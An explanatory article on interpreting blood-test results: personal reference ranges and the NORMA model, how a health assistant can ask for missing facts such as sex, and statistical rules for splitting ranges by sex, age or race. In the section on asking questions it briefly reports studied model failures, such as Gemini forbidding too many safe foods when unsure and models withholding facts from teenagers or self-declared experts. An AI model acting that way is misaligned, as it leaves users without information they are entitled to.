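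The resulting personal ranges were typically less than half as wide as the population's. One patient's white cell count stayed near 6 thousand per microlitre for two decades. This patient's personal range was 4.5 to 8.1, while the hospital's range was 4.5 to 11.0. A count of 10 would therefore be normal by the hospital's range but well above the patient's own.

Among apparently healthy adults, the risk of dying within ten years also varied with the setpoint, by more than five percentage points. Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Blood Count Could Lead to Early Intervention for Common Diseases* describes two- to four-fold differences in relative risk for several diseases, comparable to those from common screening factors.

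But a setpoint can move for ordinary reasons. Foy and colleagues found that haematocrit settles at a higher level after menopause, as blood loss falls, and that pregnancy can leave a lasting change in the red cells. A personal range from a woman's forties may therefore be wrong in her sixties.

### NORMA and the risk of overfitting

Shah and colleagues tested personal ranges on a much larger scale, using nearly 2 billion measurements of 30 common blood tests, and found a serious problem. They built an alternative called NORMA, which combines a person's history with the population range.

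NORMA is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, but the researchers trained it on 3.4 million sequences of laboratory results instead of text. It receives the person's age and sex, their earlier results for one test and the time between them. Each earlier result is labelled low, normal or high according to the population range. NORMA also receives a label for the next result and predicts the spread of values that result could take. During training, the researchers give it the true label. To produce a reference range, they set the label to "normal" and take the middle 95% of the predicted spread. The range is therefore where this person's next result should fall if it is normal.

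The largest trial used the records of 1.45 million adults at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Population ranges flagged 29.6% of results as abnormal, NORMA flagged 39.1% and purely personal ranges flagged 46.8%. The 29.6% is far above the 5% expected in healthy people, probably because people who have the same test repeatedly are often ill. In American intensive care, purely personal ranges flagged 68.1%.

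Much of the excess comes from overfitting, or treating chance variation in a short history as a fixed trait. For example, if someone's results vary purely by chance around a steady level, and their range is set at two standard deviations either side of the average, with both figures calculated from only five results, the sixth result will fall outside the range about 14% of the time, nearly three times the intended share. When the five results happen to be similar, the range is too narrow and normal variation causes false alarms.

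This may also explain why the two teams disagree about how useful personal ranges are. Foy and colleagues found that, for nearly every part of the blood count, a result outside the personal range was a stronger sign of mortality risk than one outside the hospital's range. Shah and colleagues found that flags from personal ranges in the Israeli data had almost no link with death. In its comparison, Foy's team used the average standard deviation across all its patients, whereas Shah's team estimated a separate one for each person. In the example above, using a well-established standard deviation reduces false alarms from 14% to about 7%. The patients also differed, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

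### What NORMA adds

Overall, NORMA predicted death about as well as the population ranges did. The researchers measured this with the concordance index, the chance that, of two people, the one who dies sooner had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing would score 0.5. In Israel, NORMA scored 0.752, population ranges 0.758 and purely personal ranges 0.748. The predictions also used age and sex, which probably accounted for most of their accuracy and left little room for the choice of range to affect the scores.

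Shah and colleagues argue that NORMA's value lies in flagging results that population ranges classify as normal. In Israel, it flagged 12% of these results, compared with 27% for purely personal ranges, and the patients it flagged had worse outcomes. Of every 100, 30 died during a follow-up of up to ten years and 46 developed chronic kidney disease, compared with 24 and 39 for purely personal ranges.

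NORMA looks good in that comparison because its rival is weak. A fairer test is whether the people NORMA flags do worse than everyone else with a normal result, and the intensive care data allow a rough check for creatinine. Of the patients whose creatinine was within the population range, 6.8% died in hospital, compared with about 10% of those NORMA flagged. The flag gives some information about the risk of death, but it identified only 15% of the patients who died.

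NORMA may also give earlier warning. In Israel, population ranges flagged 49% of the cases that NORMA had flagged, a median of 8.7 months later. Population ranges often flag results in this group, so some of those later flags would have happened anyway.

The study did not test one of the main attractions of personal ranges. Some healthy people always have a result slightly outside the population range, and a personal range could spare them a false alarm at every check-up. But the researchers counted any result outside the population range as abnormal under all three methods, so NORMA could add flags but not remove them. They also excluded people whose own average lay outside the population range, who have the most to gain from a personal one.

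They had a good reason for the exclusion, because a personal range assumes that the person was well when the earlier samples were taken. If a man has been bleeding slowly from the bowel for years, his low haemoglobin becomes his baseline, and the next low result will count as normal under his personal range. A population range would often prevent this false reassurance. NORMA reduces the danger by always predicting a normal result, however long the history. It probably can't remove the danger, because disease can lower a man's haemoglobin from 165 g/L to 142 g/L without taking it outside the men's range, and NORMA would then have only the lower values to learn from.

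NORMA also uses no information about a person's medicines or other illnesses. All of the evidence for it comes from old records, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors see its ranges.

### Users with a single result

Someone who asks an assistant "creatinine 1.2, is that normal?" has given it one number and no history. The Israeli trial required five or more earlier results at least 90 days apart, which take a year or more to collect. Shah and colleagues suggest that NORMA could help people with shorter histories, but all three of their trials required at least five measurements.

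An assistant can ask for older results, which many patients could find in their online records, but it then has to check that the results are comparable. Blood counts are easier to compare because modern analysers have an imprecision of around 1% or less, according to Foy and colleagues. Ferritin is harder, because manufacturers' tests disagree so much that a patient who changes laboratories could seem to have lost a large part of their iron stores.

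Shah's team has released NORMA's code and a public web page for using it, so a developer could connect an assistant to it instead of having the language model estimate a range. For most users, though, comparing a new result with their old ones is more realistic. Two or three old reports are too few for a reliable personal range, but they are enough to show that someone's haemoglobin has fallen from 165 to 135.

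## The case for a conditional answer that asks for what is missing

Most people who paste in a single result could supply the facts the assistant lacks. They know their sex and age, and the laboratory's range is usually on the report they are copying from. Under the third policy, the assistant uses these facts when it has them and asks for missing ones only when they would change its answer.

### The procedure

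An assistant could follow five steps:

1. If the report gives a printed range, use it.
2. If not, state a range from a named source and say whom it covers.
3. Compare the result with the range for every group the user might plausibly belong to.
4. If the verdict is the same for all of them, give it. If it differs, say how, and ask for the fact that decides it.
5. Name the symptoms and values that need medical care whatever the range.

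Take the invented haemoglobin ranges of 130–170 g/L for men and 115–155 g/L for women. The assistant can call a result of 140 normal and a result of 110 low without knowing the person's sex, because 140 is inside both ranges and 110 is below both. A result of 125 is low for a man but normal for a woman. With these ranges, the assistant needs to know the person's sex only if the result is between 115 and 130 or between 155 and 170.

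For most of the tests in the Lab-AI study, a model would not need to ask anything about the person, because MedlinePlus gave a single range for everyone.

A printed range accounts for the laboratory's method, but not always for the patient's group. If a man's report gives one range for both sexes, such as 115–170, an assistant that stopped at step 1 would call his result of 125 normal. It should go on to step 3 and tell him that many laboratories would consider that low for a man.

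When the assistant doesn't have the printed range, it also has to allow for differences between laboratories. A woman's result of 118 g/L is normal on the invented range but low on the 120–150 g/L that Rochester Regional Health gives as typical. Asking her sex would not help here, so the assistant should ask for the range on her report.

A result of 140 can still be a large fall from a person's earlier results. The assistant can't ask every user about their history, but it can explain in a sentence that such a fall matters even when the result is within the range.

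### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the assistant has a result of 125 and some hint of the user's sex, and can either guess or ask. Let p be the chance that the user is a man. If the assistant says "normal", it misses a low result with probability p, so the expected harm is p × the harm of a miss. If it says "low", the expected harm is (1 − p) × the harm of a false alarm. Asking takes a little of the user's time and patience, whatever their sex.

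The table uses illustrative penalties of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a question.

| Chance that the user is a man | Say "normal" | Say "low" | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Say "normal" |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Say "low" |

In the second row, the assistant is 90% sure that the user is a woman, yet asking still has less than a quarter of the expected loss of either verdict. The assistant has to be more than 98% sure that the user is a woman (p below 2%) before the expected loss of answering "normal" falls below 0.2, the loss from asking. It has to be only 80% sure that the user is a man (p above 80%) before the expected loss of answering "low" falls below the same level.

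The 10% row is close to the best case for asking. Guessing either verdict has the same expected loss, 0.91, when p is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A question that added a loss of more than 0.91 would never be worth asking.

The calculation also assumes that the user replies. If only half do, and the assistant treats everyone else's result as low, the expected loss from asking in the 10% case is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.65, which is still less than the 0.9 from guessing. The two losses are equal when about 22% of users reply.

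The assistant can protect people who don't reply by giving both verdicts along with its question. Most adults who read "low for a man, normal for a woman" can pick the half that applies to them. A search summary, which usually gets no reply, could also give both verdicts. This works well for one fact with two possible answers, but three yes-or-no facts produce eight combinations, and few people would read eight verdicts to find their own. A question is much easier for the reader in those cases.

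### Telling whether a missing fact matters

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has more than one meaning, from an underspecified one, which has a clear meaning but lacks the facts needed to answer it. "Haemoglobin 125, is that normal?" is underspecified. The assistant has to notice which facts are missing and then work out whether they could change the answer.

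In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the second task, using 15 medical scoring systems. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no further fact could change the high-risk classification. A patient who has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anything from 1 to 4.

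The researchers gave each model pairs of cases with facts missing from both. In one case the verdict was already settled despite the missing facts, and the model had to say which. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With reasoning switched off, the models chose wrongly in 34% to 43% of pairs. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 1.7% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 12.5%.

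The researchers then added another relevant fact to the unsettled case, one that still didn't settle it. Opus's error rate rose to 23.3%, and the three smaller models also did worse. GPT-5.5's error rate rose to 5.0%, but that increase could be due to chance. All five models tended to treat the case as settled because it had more facts. If assistants make the same mistake with blood results, a user who mentions their age, symptoms and medicines but not their sex may be more likely to get an unconditional verdict on a haemoglobin of 125.

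Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but a developer doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. For reference ranges, the check in step 3 is simple arithmetic, so ordinary software can compare 125 with every group's range on file, find that the interpretation differs between men and women, and instruct the model to ask for the patient's sex.

### Do assistants ask?

The best-known test of this behaviour is HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, of which there are 48,562 according to *Medmarks* (2026). According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response's score is its total divided by the most it could have earned, with negative totals counted as zero. In one group of conversations, called context-seeking,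 an important detail is missing and the model should ask for it. Some criteria also give points for not asking about unnecessary details, so a model can't do well by asking about everything.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to score Google's AI Overviews. On 495 context-seeking questions, the Overviews earned 35.2% of the available points. Of the answers whose marking scheme included a penalty for inaccurate or harmful content, 14.3% incurred it. The scores cover only accuracy and completeness, so they don't show how often the Overviews pointed out a missing fact. The Overviews did worst, at 19.5%, on questions about global health, where a good answer has to suit local conditions. British charities raised a similar problem with the liver ranges from India and America.

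Ravichandran and colleagues did report a score for context-seeking, but they work for Synduct, the company whose product they were testing. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, their assistant scored 0.62 for context-seeking and 0.68 overall.

HealthBench is also becoming less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a ranking of 22 models, left it out because it did not separate current models well. It uses HealthBench Professional instead, a 2026 successor with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Among the ten highest-ranked models, gathering and clarifying information was the weakest of eight skills, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. The best model at this was GPT-6 Astra, with 74.2%, and the worst was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 55.2%. Clinicians probably include more of the relevant facts than patients do, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the same models handle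 a one-line question from the public.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares the company's models with doctors on questions closer to the public's. The company says that doctors with unlimited time and internet access wrote answers to health conversations, and that a separate panel judged these against the models' answers. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than either the doctors or older models did. OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own product, but the comparison with doctors is useful because a doctor's written reply can also skip a necessary question.

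*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions in general, found that models often recognised that a question was ambiguous but rarely asked for clarification. They asked even less often when given retrieved text. This could be a problem for step 2, because an assistant that has just looked up a range may be more likely to apply it without asking whom it covers.

How a developer sets up the task seems to matter. In *PSEBench* (2026), models sorted reports of patient safety incidents and had a dedicated "ask" action. On 1,362 cases with a missing fact, the leading commercial models produced about one question per case, while models specialised in medicine produced almost none. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, produced four or more questions in most cases, but these rarely concerned the missing fact.

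Developers can also train for the behaviour. The Korean company NAVER trained a medical model, described in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), partly on example answers written under instructions resembling the conditional policy. The instructions were to point out any gap that might seriously alter the answer, ask the user specific questions where necessary, and state any assumptions without inventing facts about the patient. With reasoning on, the finished model scored 59.2 on HealthBench Professional, up from 42.0 before training. The training had several other parts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to these instructions.

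### How much context changes the answer

Asking for missing information is worthwhile only if the answer improves the model's interpretation. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026) shows how much one piece of context can change the interpretation of a blood count. Researchers at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, gave the three models the reports of 100 patients with blood diseases and asked for the most likely diagnosis. When they removed the doctor's initial suspicion from the prompt, GPT-5's share of correct first diagnoses fell from 93% to 79%, DeepSeek R1's from 92% to 77% and Grok 4's from 89% to 72%.

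The models lost accuracy even though the prompt always included the correct printed range for every value. This counts against any policy that treats the printed range as all an assistant needs. But a doctor's suspicion is unusually helpful context because it often comes close to naming the disease, and few people who paste a result into a chatbot could supply that. The study also excluded patients with normal blood counts, so it can't show whether context prevents false alarms in healthy people.

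In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of asking for missing information. They hid some of the symptoms in 1,034 cases and built a program to recover them through a few questions. The program chose each question from a map of diseases and symptoms, and a language model only worded it. Five models then ranked the exact diagnosis first in 58% to 71% of cases, compared with at most 11% when they answered without asking. Answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have been correct in 29% of cases.

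Because the researchers designed the cases to be unanswerable without the hidden facts, the gain on ordinary questions would be much smaller. The gain was also smaller for broad categories of disease, which the models identified in 75% to 84% of cases without asking and about 90% after asking. Similarly, the assistant can judge a haemoglobin result of 110 correctly without asking a question, but not a result of 125.

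In a second test, on whether a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition, asking sometimes led a model to approve more unsafe foods. Of 186 unsafe foods, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 without asking and 6 after asking, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly approved 5 without asking and 26 after. Gemini tended to forbid too much when it did not know the person's condition. With more information, it rejected fewer safe foods but approved more unsafe ones. A developer who adds questions to an assistant should therefore check for both kinds of error.

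### Facts that every user should get

An assistant that asks people about themselves may then change more of its answer than it should. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in advice about quitting smoking. They put four questions to six models in the voices of 12 invented people, aged 16 to 68, who claimed different levels of expertise. They ran each combination five times with an extra instruction and five times without it, which produced 2,880 answers.

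Every model named prescription medicines less often to the teenagers. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to the 40-year-olds. Five of the six models also gave fewer basic facts to people who claimed expertise. Out of seven facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the novices 4.2 on average and the experts 2.7. The invented people also differed in their jobs and smoking histories, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. Still, a model should not tell a nurse less about warning signs because she mentions her job when she asks about her haemoglobin.

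The extra instruction was a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should get whenever they are relevant. The models could still adapt their tone and vocabulary. With this instruction, the gap between age groups in how often answers named medicines fell to 10 percentage points or less in all six models. On the three questions that were not about pregnancy, five models gave more facts, though one of these increases could be due to chance. Grok 4.3 gave fewer, down from 6.1 to 5.5, as its answers shrank to less than half their original length. A developer would need to test such an instruction on each model separately.

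Yousefi and colleagues warn against setting the same floor for everyone. American guidelines do not recommend prescription medicines for teenagers who smoke, so a good answer to a 16-year-old might name them and explain why they are not the first choice. The researchers counted words and did not judge the advice, so they can't tell from their figures whether an answer gave that explanation or recommended the medicines.

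A minimum standard for answers about blood results would have the same structure. Every user should get the range, its source, the people it covers and the signs that need urgent care. The range should differ where healthy groups differ, as young children and adults do. The age or sex a user gives should decide which range applies, but should not remove the warning about black stools or chest pain.

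### The charities' letter

In November 2026, 115 British health charities and membership organisations signed an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for AI. The Patient Information Forum led the campaign with large charities such as Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. The signatories want the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health system and patients' groups to agree minimum safety standards for AI-generated health information.

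The Patient Information Forum's *A UK Framework for Safer AI-Generated Health Information* also calls for AI systems in the UK to prioritise and cite verified sources from the NHS and British organisations. The systems should warn users that the information is AI-generated and may be wrong, and direct them to NHS services and support organisations. The signatories want guidance on high-risk topics too.

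Liver UK, which signed, objects that AI answers sometimes give British users foreign information that is wrong for them. Steps 2 and 5 would address much of this complaint, because the assistant would name its source, say whom the range covers and tell people when to get help. But a verified British source can't show which British laboratory tested the blood, and the listed demands don't include asking the user. A general warning that AI may be wrong also helps less than a specific one, such as telling a man with a haemoglobin of 125 that the range he has just read is for women.

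The charities' point about foreign ranges is correct, though they have interests of their own. The Patient Information Forum reports that more than six in ten health charities have lost website traffic since AI summaries appeared. The letter also calls for the verification scheme to build on the PIF TICK, a quality mark that the Forum runs.

### Objections: length, unknown facts and race

A conditional answer can be short, which matters because people may not read a long one full of conditions. Abbasian and colleagues argue that a list of plausible answers with several caveats can overwhelm or mislead patients, and only experiments with users can establish what readers take from caveats. For a result of 125, a conditional answer of about 50 words might read: "According to Hospital X, 125 g/L is low for a man (130–170) and normal for a woman (115–155). Which applies to you? If your report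 prints its own range, use that instead. Get urgent medical help if you have chest pain, black stools or trouble breathing, whatever your range." For results of 110 and 140, the assistant can leave out the question and start with the verdict.

The smoking study also suggests that models can shorten their answers without losing content. Under the factual-floor instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers shrank from about 1,120 words to 600, while the number of facts in its answers to non-pregnancy questions rose from 4.4 to 5.8. Yousefi and colleagues did not test whether people read the shorter answers.

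Some users won't know what the assistant asks them. Someone in the first weeks of pregnancy may not know that they are pregnant, and hardly anyone knows which company made the analyser that tested their blood. The assistant should ask for things people can provide, such as the laboratory's name or a photograph of the report instead of the method. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates essential questions from useful ones and gives credit for an essential question even if the patient can't answer it. That is a fair way to mark a model, but the user still needs a verdict. If they don't know the answer, the assistant should give both verdicts and say which error is worse. With the illustrative weights for the two errors, it should lean towards "low" unless "low" has less than about a 9% chance of being right.

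Race is harder to ask about. Even if the assistant explains its reason, as the survey by Diao and colleagues suggests it should, some people will take offence, especially if they asked only about a blood test. The comparison can allow for this by raising the penalty for asking from 0.2 to 0.5. If the other penalties stay the same, asking is then worthwhile only when p, now the chance that the user belongs to the group for which the result is abnormal, is between 5% and 50%.

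Asking about race can also lead the assistant to misjudge a result. Many people in the multinational survey did not think the categories represented them well, and someone of mixed ancestry may have to choose a category that fits badly. The assistant would then apply that group's range as if the answer were exact. Even an accurate answer is only a rough guide to what affects the result, such as a gene, diet or the amount of muscle. If the assistant can ask about that factor directly, it should, and leave race out.

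## When separate ranges classify people better

Asking about someone's sex, age or race helps an assistant only if the range for that group classifies its members better than one range for everybody. Laboratories also have to decide whether to set separate ranges, and statisticians have given them several rules for deciding, which sometimes conflict.

### One haemoglobin range for both sexes

Suppose haemoglobin averages 150 g/L in healthy men and 135 g/L in healthy women, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 10 g/L in each group. These figures give the invented ranges used in the earlier examples, about 130–170 g/L for men and 115–155 g/L for women.

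Now suppose that a laboratory pools equal numbers of men and women and makes one range. Its lower limit, L, has 2.5% of the pooled group below it:

½ × Φ((L − 135) ÷ 10) + ½ × Φ((L − 150) ÷ 10) = 0.025

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The solution is L = 118.5, and by symmetry the upper limit is 166.5.

| | Healthy women | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Below the common lower limit (118.5) | 4.9% | 0.1% |
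| Above the common upper limit (166.5) | 0.1% | 4.9% |

A single range for both sexes does not flag a man with a result of 125, although the limit for men is 130, but it does flag a healthy woman with a result of 117. Splitting the range by sex would still flag 5% of healthy people, but the flags at each end would be spread evenly between men and women.

Separate ranges help find illness. If haemoglobin in a group of men fell to an average of 125, still with a standard deviation of 10, the men's own limit would flag 71% of them and the common limit only 26%. The common limit would catch slightly more anaemic women than the women's own limit, but it would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

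### Why a significant difference is not enough

A laboratory needs more than a statistically significant difference between two groups' averages to justify splitting a range, because almost any difference is significant in a large enough study. If the averages for men and women differed by only 0.5 g/L, a study with 10,000 of each would find the difference highly significant (p < 0.001), even though the two ranges would be the same to within 0.5 g/L.

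Harris and Boyd (1990), in *On dividing reference data into subgroups to produce separate reference ranges*, showed that splitting often does little to reduce the spread between people, even when the difference in means is highly significant. They still thought a split could be necessary when the difference had a clear physiological reason, because a common range might flag the wrong share of each group.

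The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute includes their test in its guideline, *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying* (2010). The laboratory first calculates an ordinary z statistic from the two groups' means (x̄), standard deviations (s) and sizes (n):

z = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

It then compares z with a critical value that depends on the number of people:

z* = 3 × √((n₁ + n₂) ÷ 240)

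Harris and Boyd recommend separate ranges if z is larger than z*. They also recommend them if one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, even when the means are identical, because more of the group with the wider spread then falls outside a common range at both ends.

With 120 people in each group, z* is 3. For a fixed difference between means, z and z* both grow with the square root of the sample size, so sample size doesn't affect whether the test calls for a split. *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals* (Ichihara and Boyd, 2010) shows that, under this test, two groups of equal size and spread need separate ranges when their means are more than 0.387 standard deviations apart. In the haemoglobin example, that is 3.9 g/L.

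The actual difference of 15 g/L is far above this. With 120 men and 120 women, z is 11.6 and the critical value is 3. With 1,000 of each, z rises to 33.5 and the critical value to 8.7. For the trivial difference of 0.5 g/L between groups of 10,000, z is 3.5 and the critical value is 27.4, so the laboratory would keep one range.

The factor of 3 is a matter of judgement. Harris and Boyd themselves later suggested 5, which would raise the threshold from 0.387 to 0.645 standard deviations.

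Some researchers still rely on statistical significance alone. *Age-specific reference intervals for serum IgG, IgA, and IgM*, a study of Brazilian children, compared neighbouring age groups with a t-test and described this as analogous to the Harris–Boyd approach. But the t-test lacks the critical value that rises with sample size, which is what makes the Harris–Boyd approach useful.

### Counting the people outside

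Ari Lahti, a Norwegian hospital chemist, objected that z compares the means of the two groups, when a range is useful because of its limits. In a summary of a doctoral thesis for Klinisk Biokemi i Norden (2005), Lahti explains that Harris and Boyd wanted to keep the share of each group outside each common limit between 1% and 4%. They used the distance between means as a stand-in for that share, and based the link between the two on only ten simulations per observation.

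In *Objective Criteria for Partitioning Gaussian-distributed Reference Values into Subgroups*, Lahti, Boyd and colleagues recommend separate ranges if at least 4.1% of a group falls outside one of the common limits, and a common range if the share is no more than 3.2%. If the share is between those figures, the laboratory has to decide on other grounds. They derived the figures from how much measurement bias laboratories in one region can tolerate while sharing a range.

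Small differences between these percentages matter because their possible range is narrow. When two groups of equal size are pooled, at most 5% of either group can fall beyond a given limit, since only 2.5% of the whole pool lies there. The 4.9% of women below the common haemoglobin limit is therefore close to the maximum.

Large surveys that cover several centres often use a third measure, the standard deviation ratio, which divides the spread between the group averages by the spread between individuals. Ichihara and Boyd report using a cut-off of 0.4 in one survey and 0.3 in a larger one, where 0.3 better matched the usual decisions about whether to give men and women separate ranges. The ratio works for more than two groups and can allow for several factors at once. But like z, it describes the middle of the distribution, so *Establishment of reference intervals of clinical chemistry analytes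 for the adult population*, an Egyptian study, added a second index that compares the groups' limits directly.

The guideline publishes calcium and liver enzyme (ALT) results for 120 male and 120 female medical students in Virginia, so all three measures can be applied to real data. The table also includes the invented haemoglobin figures and a recent study of FGF23, a hormone that controls phosphate.

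| Men compared with women | z | z* | Standard deviation ratio | Largest share of one sex outside a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (invented, 120 of each) | 11.6 | 3.0 | 1.06 | 4.9% |
| ALT | 7.2 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 4.2% |
| Calcium | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 3.3% |
| FGF23 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.37 | about 3.9% |

The Harris–Boyd test would split all four. By Lahti's thresholds, only haemoglobin and ALT clearly need it, and ALT only just.

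For calcium, the women's range in the guideline was 8.9–10.2 mg/dL and the men's 9.2–10.3, a difference that may be no larger than the imprecision of the test. The guideline concludes that a laboratory may reasonably use 9.1–10.3 for both. Counting the women outside that shared range doesn't give a clear answer either, because three more women had results exactly at the lower limit of 9.1. If the laboratory treated those results as outside the limit, the share of women outside it would rise from 3.3% to 5.8%. Lahti had the same problem with tied results in Nordic data on electrolytes.

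The 4.2% for ALT comes from the lower limit, where results aren't a concern. The upper limit matters, and 3.3% of the men and 0.8% of the women exceeded it. But a woman with an ALT of 50 would be below the common limit of 54 and above the women's limit of 46, so there is still a case for separate ranges.

The FGF23 study shows that the decision to separate ranges can depend on which formula is used. In *Reference intervals for intact FGF 23 in healthy Korean adults*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured the hormone in 193 men and 193 women. They decided against separate ranges partly because z was 5.17, just below their critical value of 5.38. Their formula for the critical value divides the number of people by 120, but the guideline divides by 240. The guideline's formula gives 3.80, and by that standard they should have split the range. Their other reason was that the uncertainty around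 the men's and women's limits overlapped. The estimated share outside, 3.9%, falls in Lahti's undecided zone.

### Groups of unequal size

A more serious weakness appears when one group is much smaller than the other, as ethnic minorities in a reference sample often are. Lahti points out that Harris and Boyd simulated groups of equal size, and that the share of each group outside the limits changes with the groups' relative sizes.

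A sample might include 1,080 people from a majority and 120 from a minority, with a standard deviation of 10 g/L in both groups. The minority's mean could then be almost 6.5 g/L lower than the majority's before the difference met the Harris–Boyd threshold for separate ranges. At that point, about 7.7% of healthy people in the minority would fall below the common limit, three times the intended share. If the groups were equal in size, the threshold would be met when about 3.6% of healthy people in the group with the lower mean fell below the limit.

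Using the common range makes little difference to the majority, because it is nearly the same as the range they would have on their own. A patient from the minority gets a range that is correctly labelled "healthy adults" but has the wrong limits for that patient. Lahti's method can correct for the mix of groups, but only if the laboratory knows the proportion of each.

Haeckel, Wosniok and Arzideh (2016), in *Equivalence limits of reference intervals for partitioning of population data*, avoid the problem by comparing the groups' own limits and asking whether measurement error could explain the gap. For creatinine, the upper limits were 104 µmol/L for men and 88 µmol/L for women. They would use separate ranges because this gap of 16 µmol/L is well above the 5 or so they would allow. For the liver enzyme AST, they would ignore a gap between 35 and 37 U/L. They acknowledge that their rule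 does not account for how many people each limit is based on. A gap caused by a poor estimate can therefore pass for a real difference.

### What a split costs

Ichihara and Boyd calculate that with the minimum of 120 people in a group, the 95% confidence interval around an upper limit extends about 0.39 standard deviations either way. This is almost exactly the difference between group means that meets the Harris–Boyd threshold for splitting a range. A laboratory that splits a range when the difference is near this threshold, using 120 people per group, replaces a known bias with an uncertainty of about the same size.

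They would prefer at least 400 people per group, which would halve the uncertainty. Separate ranges for men and women in each of four ten-year age bands would then take 3,200 people. Lahti also suspects that 120 is far too few.

The Virginia students show that a limit can depend on one person's result. The guideline's method sets the upper limit at the third-highest of 120 results. The women's four highest ALT results were 65, 47, 46 and 39, so their limit was 46. If someone with an ordinary result had taken the place of any one of the top three women, the limit would have been 39.

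The same fragility appears in a set of ranges for the Nordic countries, published in Klinisk Biokemi i Norden (2003). For the liver enzyme GGT, the upper limit for men under 40 was 78 U/L, with a 90% confidence interval from 56 to 168, even though the estimate came from 244 men. An assistant that quoted "78 for a man of your age" would imply far more precision than the evidence supports.

The jumps between age groups can be large. In the same set, the upper limit for women's GGT rises from 42 to 77 at age 40. Laboratories often choose these boundaries for convenience. *Principles for Estimation of Reference Intervals* (Hyltoft Petersen and Blaabjerg, 1994) reports that transferrin, the protein that carries iron, declined gradually with age, but divides the data at 50 "for practical reasons". A model such as NORMA can avoid these jumps by using the person's age in years.

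If a 39-year-old woman has a GGT of 60, an assistant can tell her that the result is above the limit for her age group but within the range for women a few months older. Her doctor would want to know whether her GGT had risen.

### Splitting by the wrong thing

Two groups can have different results because some other factor is more common in one of them. Ichihara and Boyd describe a study of 420 healthy people in which women had higher levels of the antibody IgG than men. Smokers had lower levels than non-smokers, and far more of the men smoked. When the researchers compared men and women with the same smoking status, the difference disappeared. A laboratory that had split the range by sex would have given women who smoke a range suited to women who don't.

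Hyltoft Petersen and Blaabjerg found something similar with transferrin. Women under 50 who took oestrogen had higher levels than everybody else, and the difference was greater at higher doses. The other women could share a range with the men. An assistant interpreting a high transferrin result would learn more by asking whether the patient takes the contraceptive pill than by asking the patient's sex.

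A split can also hide disease if the disease is common in the group. Recruiters try to exclude people who are ill, but Ichihara and Boyd say common conditions, such as metabolic syndrome, are the hardest to exclude. Strict criteria leave too few volunteers and cut off the ends of the distribution, while lenient criteria widen the range to include results caused by disease. Some of the rise in women's GGT after 40 may come from harmless ageing and some from fatty liver or alcohol, but the percentiles can't separate them. Iron tests have the same problem in young women, many of whom are short of iron.

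One remedy is to screen volunteers by their other test results. In Ichihara's method, the laboratory calculates provisional ranges for a set of related tests, removes people with too many abnormal results on the other tests, and repeats the process. *Establishing Ghanaian adult reference intervals for hematological parameters controlling for latent anemia* applies the same idea to blood counts. The method works only if the disease shows up in the other tests.

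None of the partitioning rules can detect this problem. If half of a group had a mild disease that shifted their results, z would be large and the share outside the common limits would be high. The group would then qualify for a separate range, which would count the results of members with the disease as normal.

### Creatine kinase and race

The strongest case for a range that depends on race is creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle and that doctors measure when they suspect muscle disease. In 1991, Harris, Wong and Shaw tested the new criteria on creatine kinase in groups defined by race and sex. They argued that a difference matters clinically when the share of a group outside the common limits is far from 2.5%, because the test then misses more disease, or raises more false alarms, than doctors expect. Hyltoft Petersen and Blaabjerg considered this application of the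 criteria a success.

*Racial variation in serum creatine kinase unrelated to lean body mass* (1990) compared 30 Black and 30 white healthy workers, matched for age, sex and body weight. Seventeen of the Black workers and four of the white workers were above the accepted upper limit of 195 IU/L. The paper also describes two healthy Black men whose doctors investigated them unnecessarily because their creatine kinase stayed high. It concludes that Black people need a separate range.

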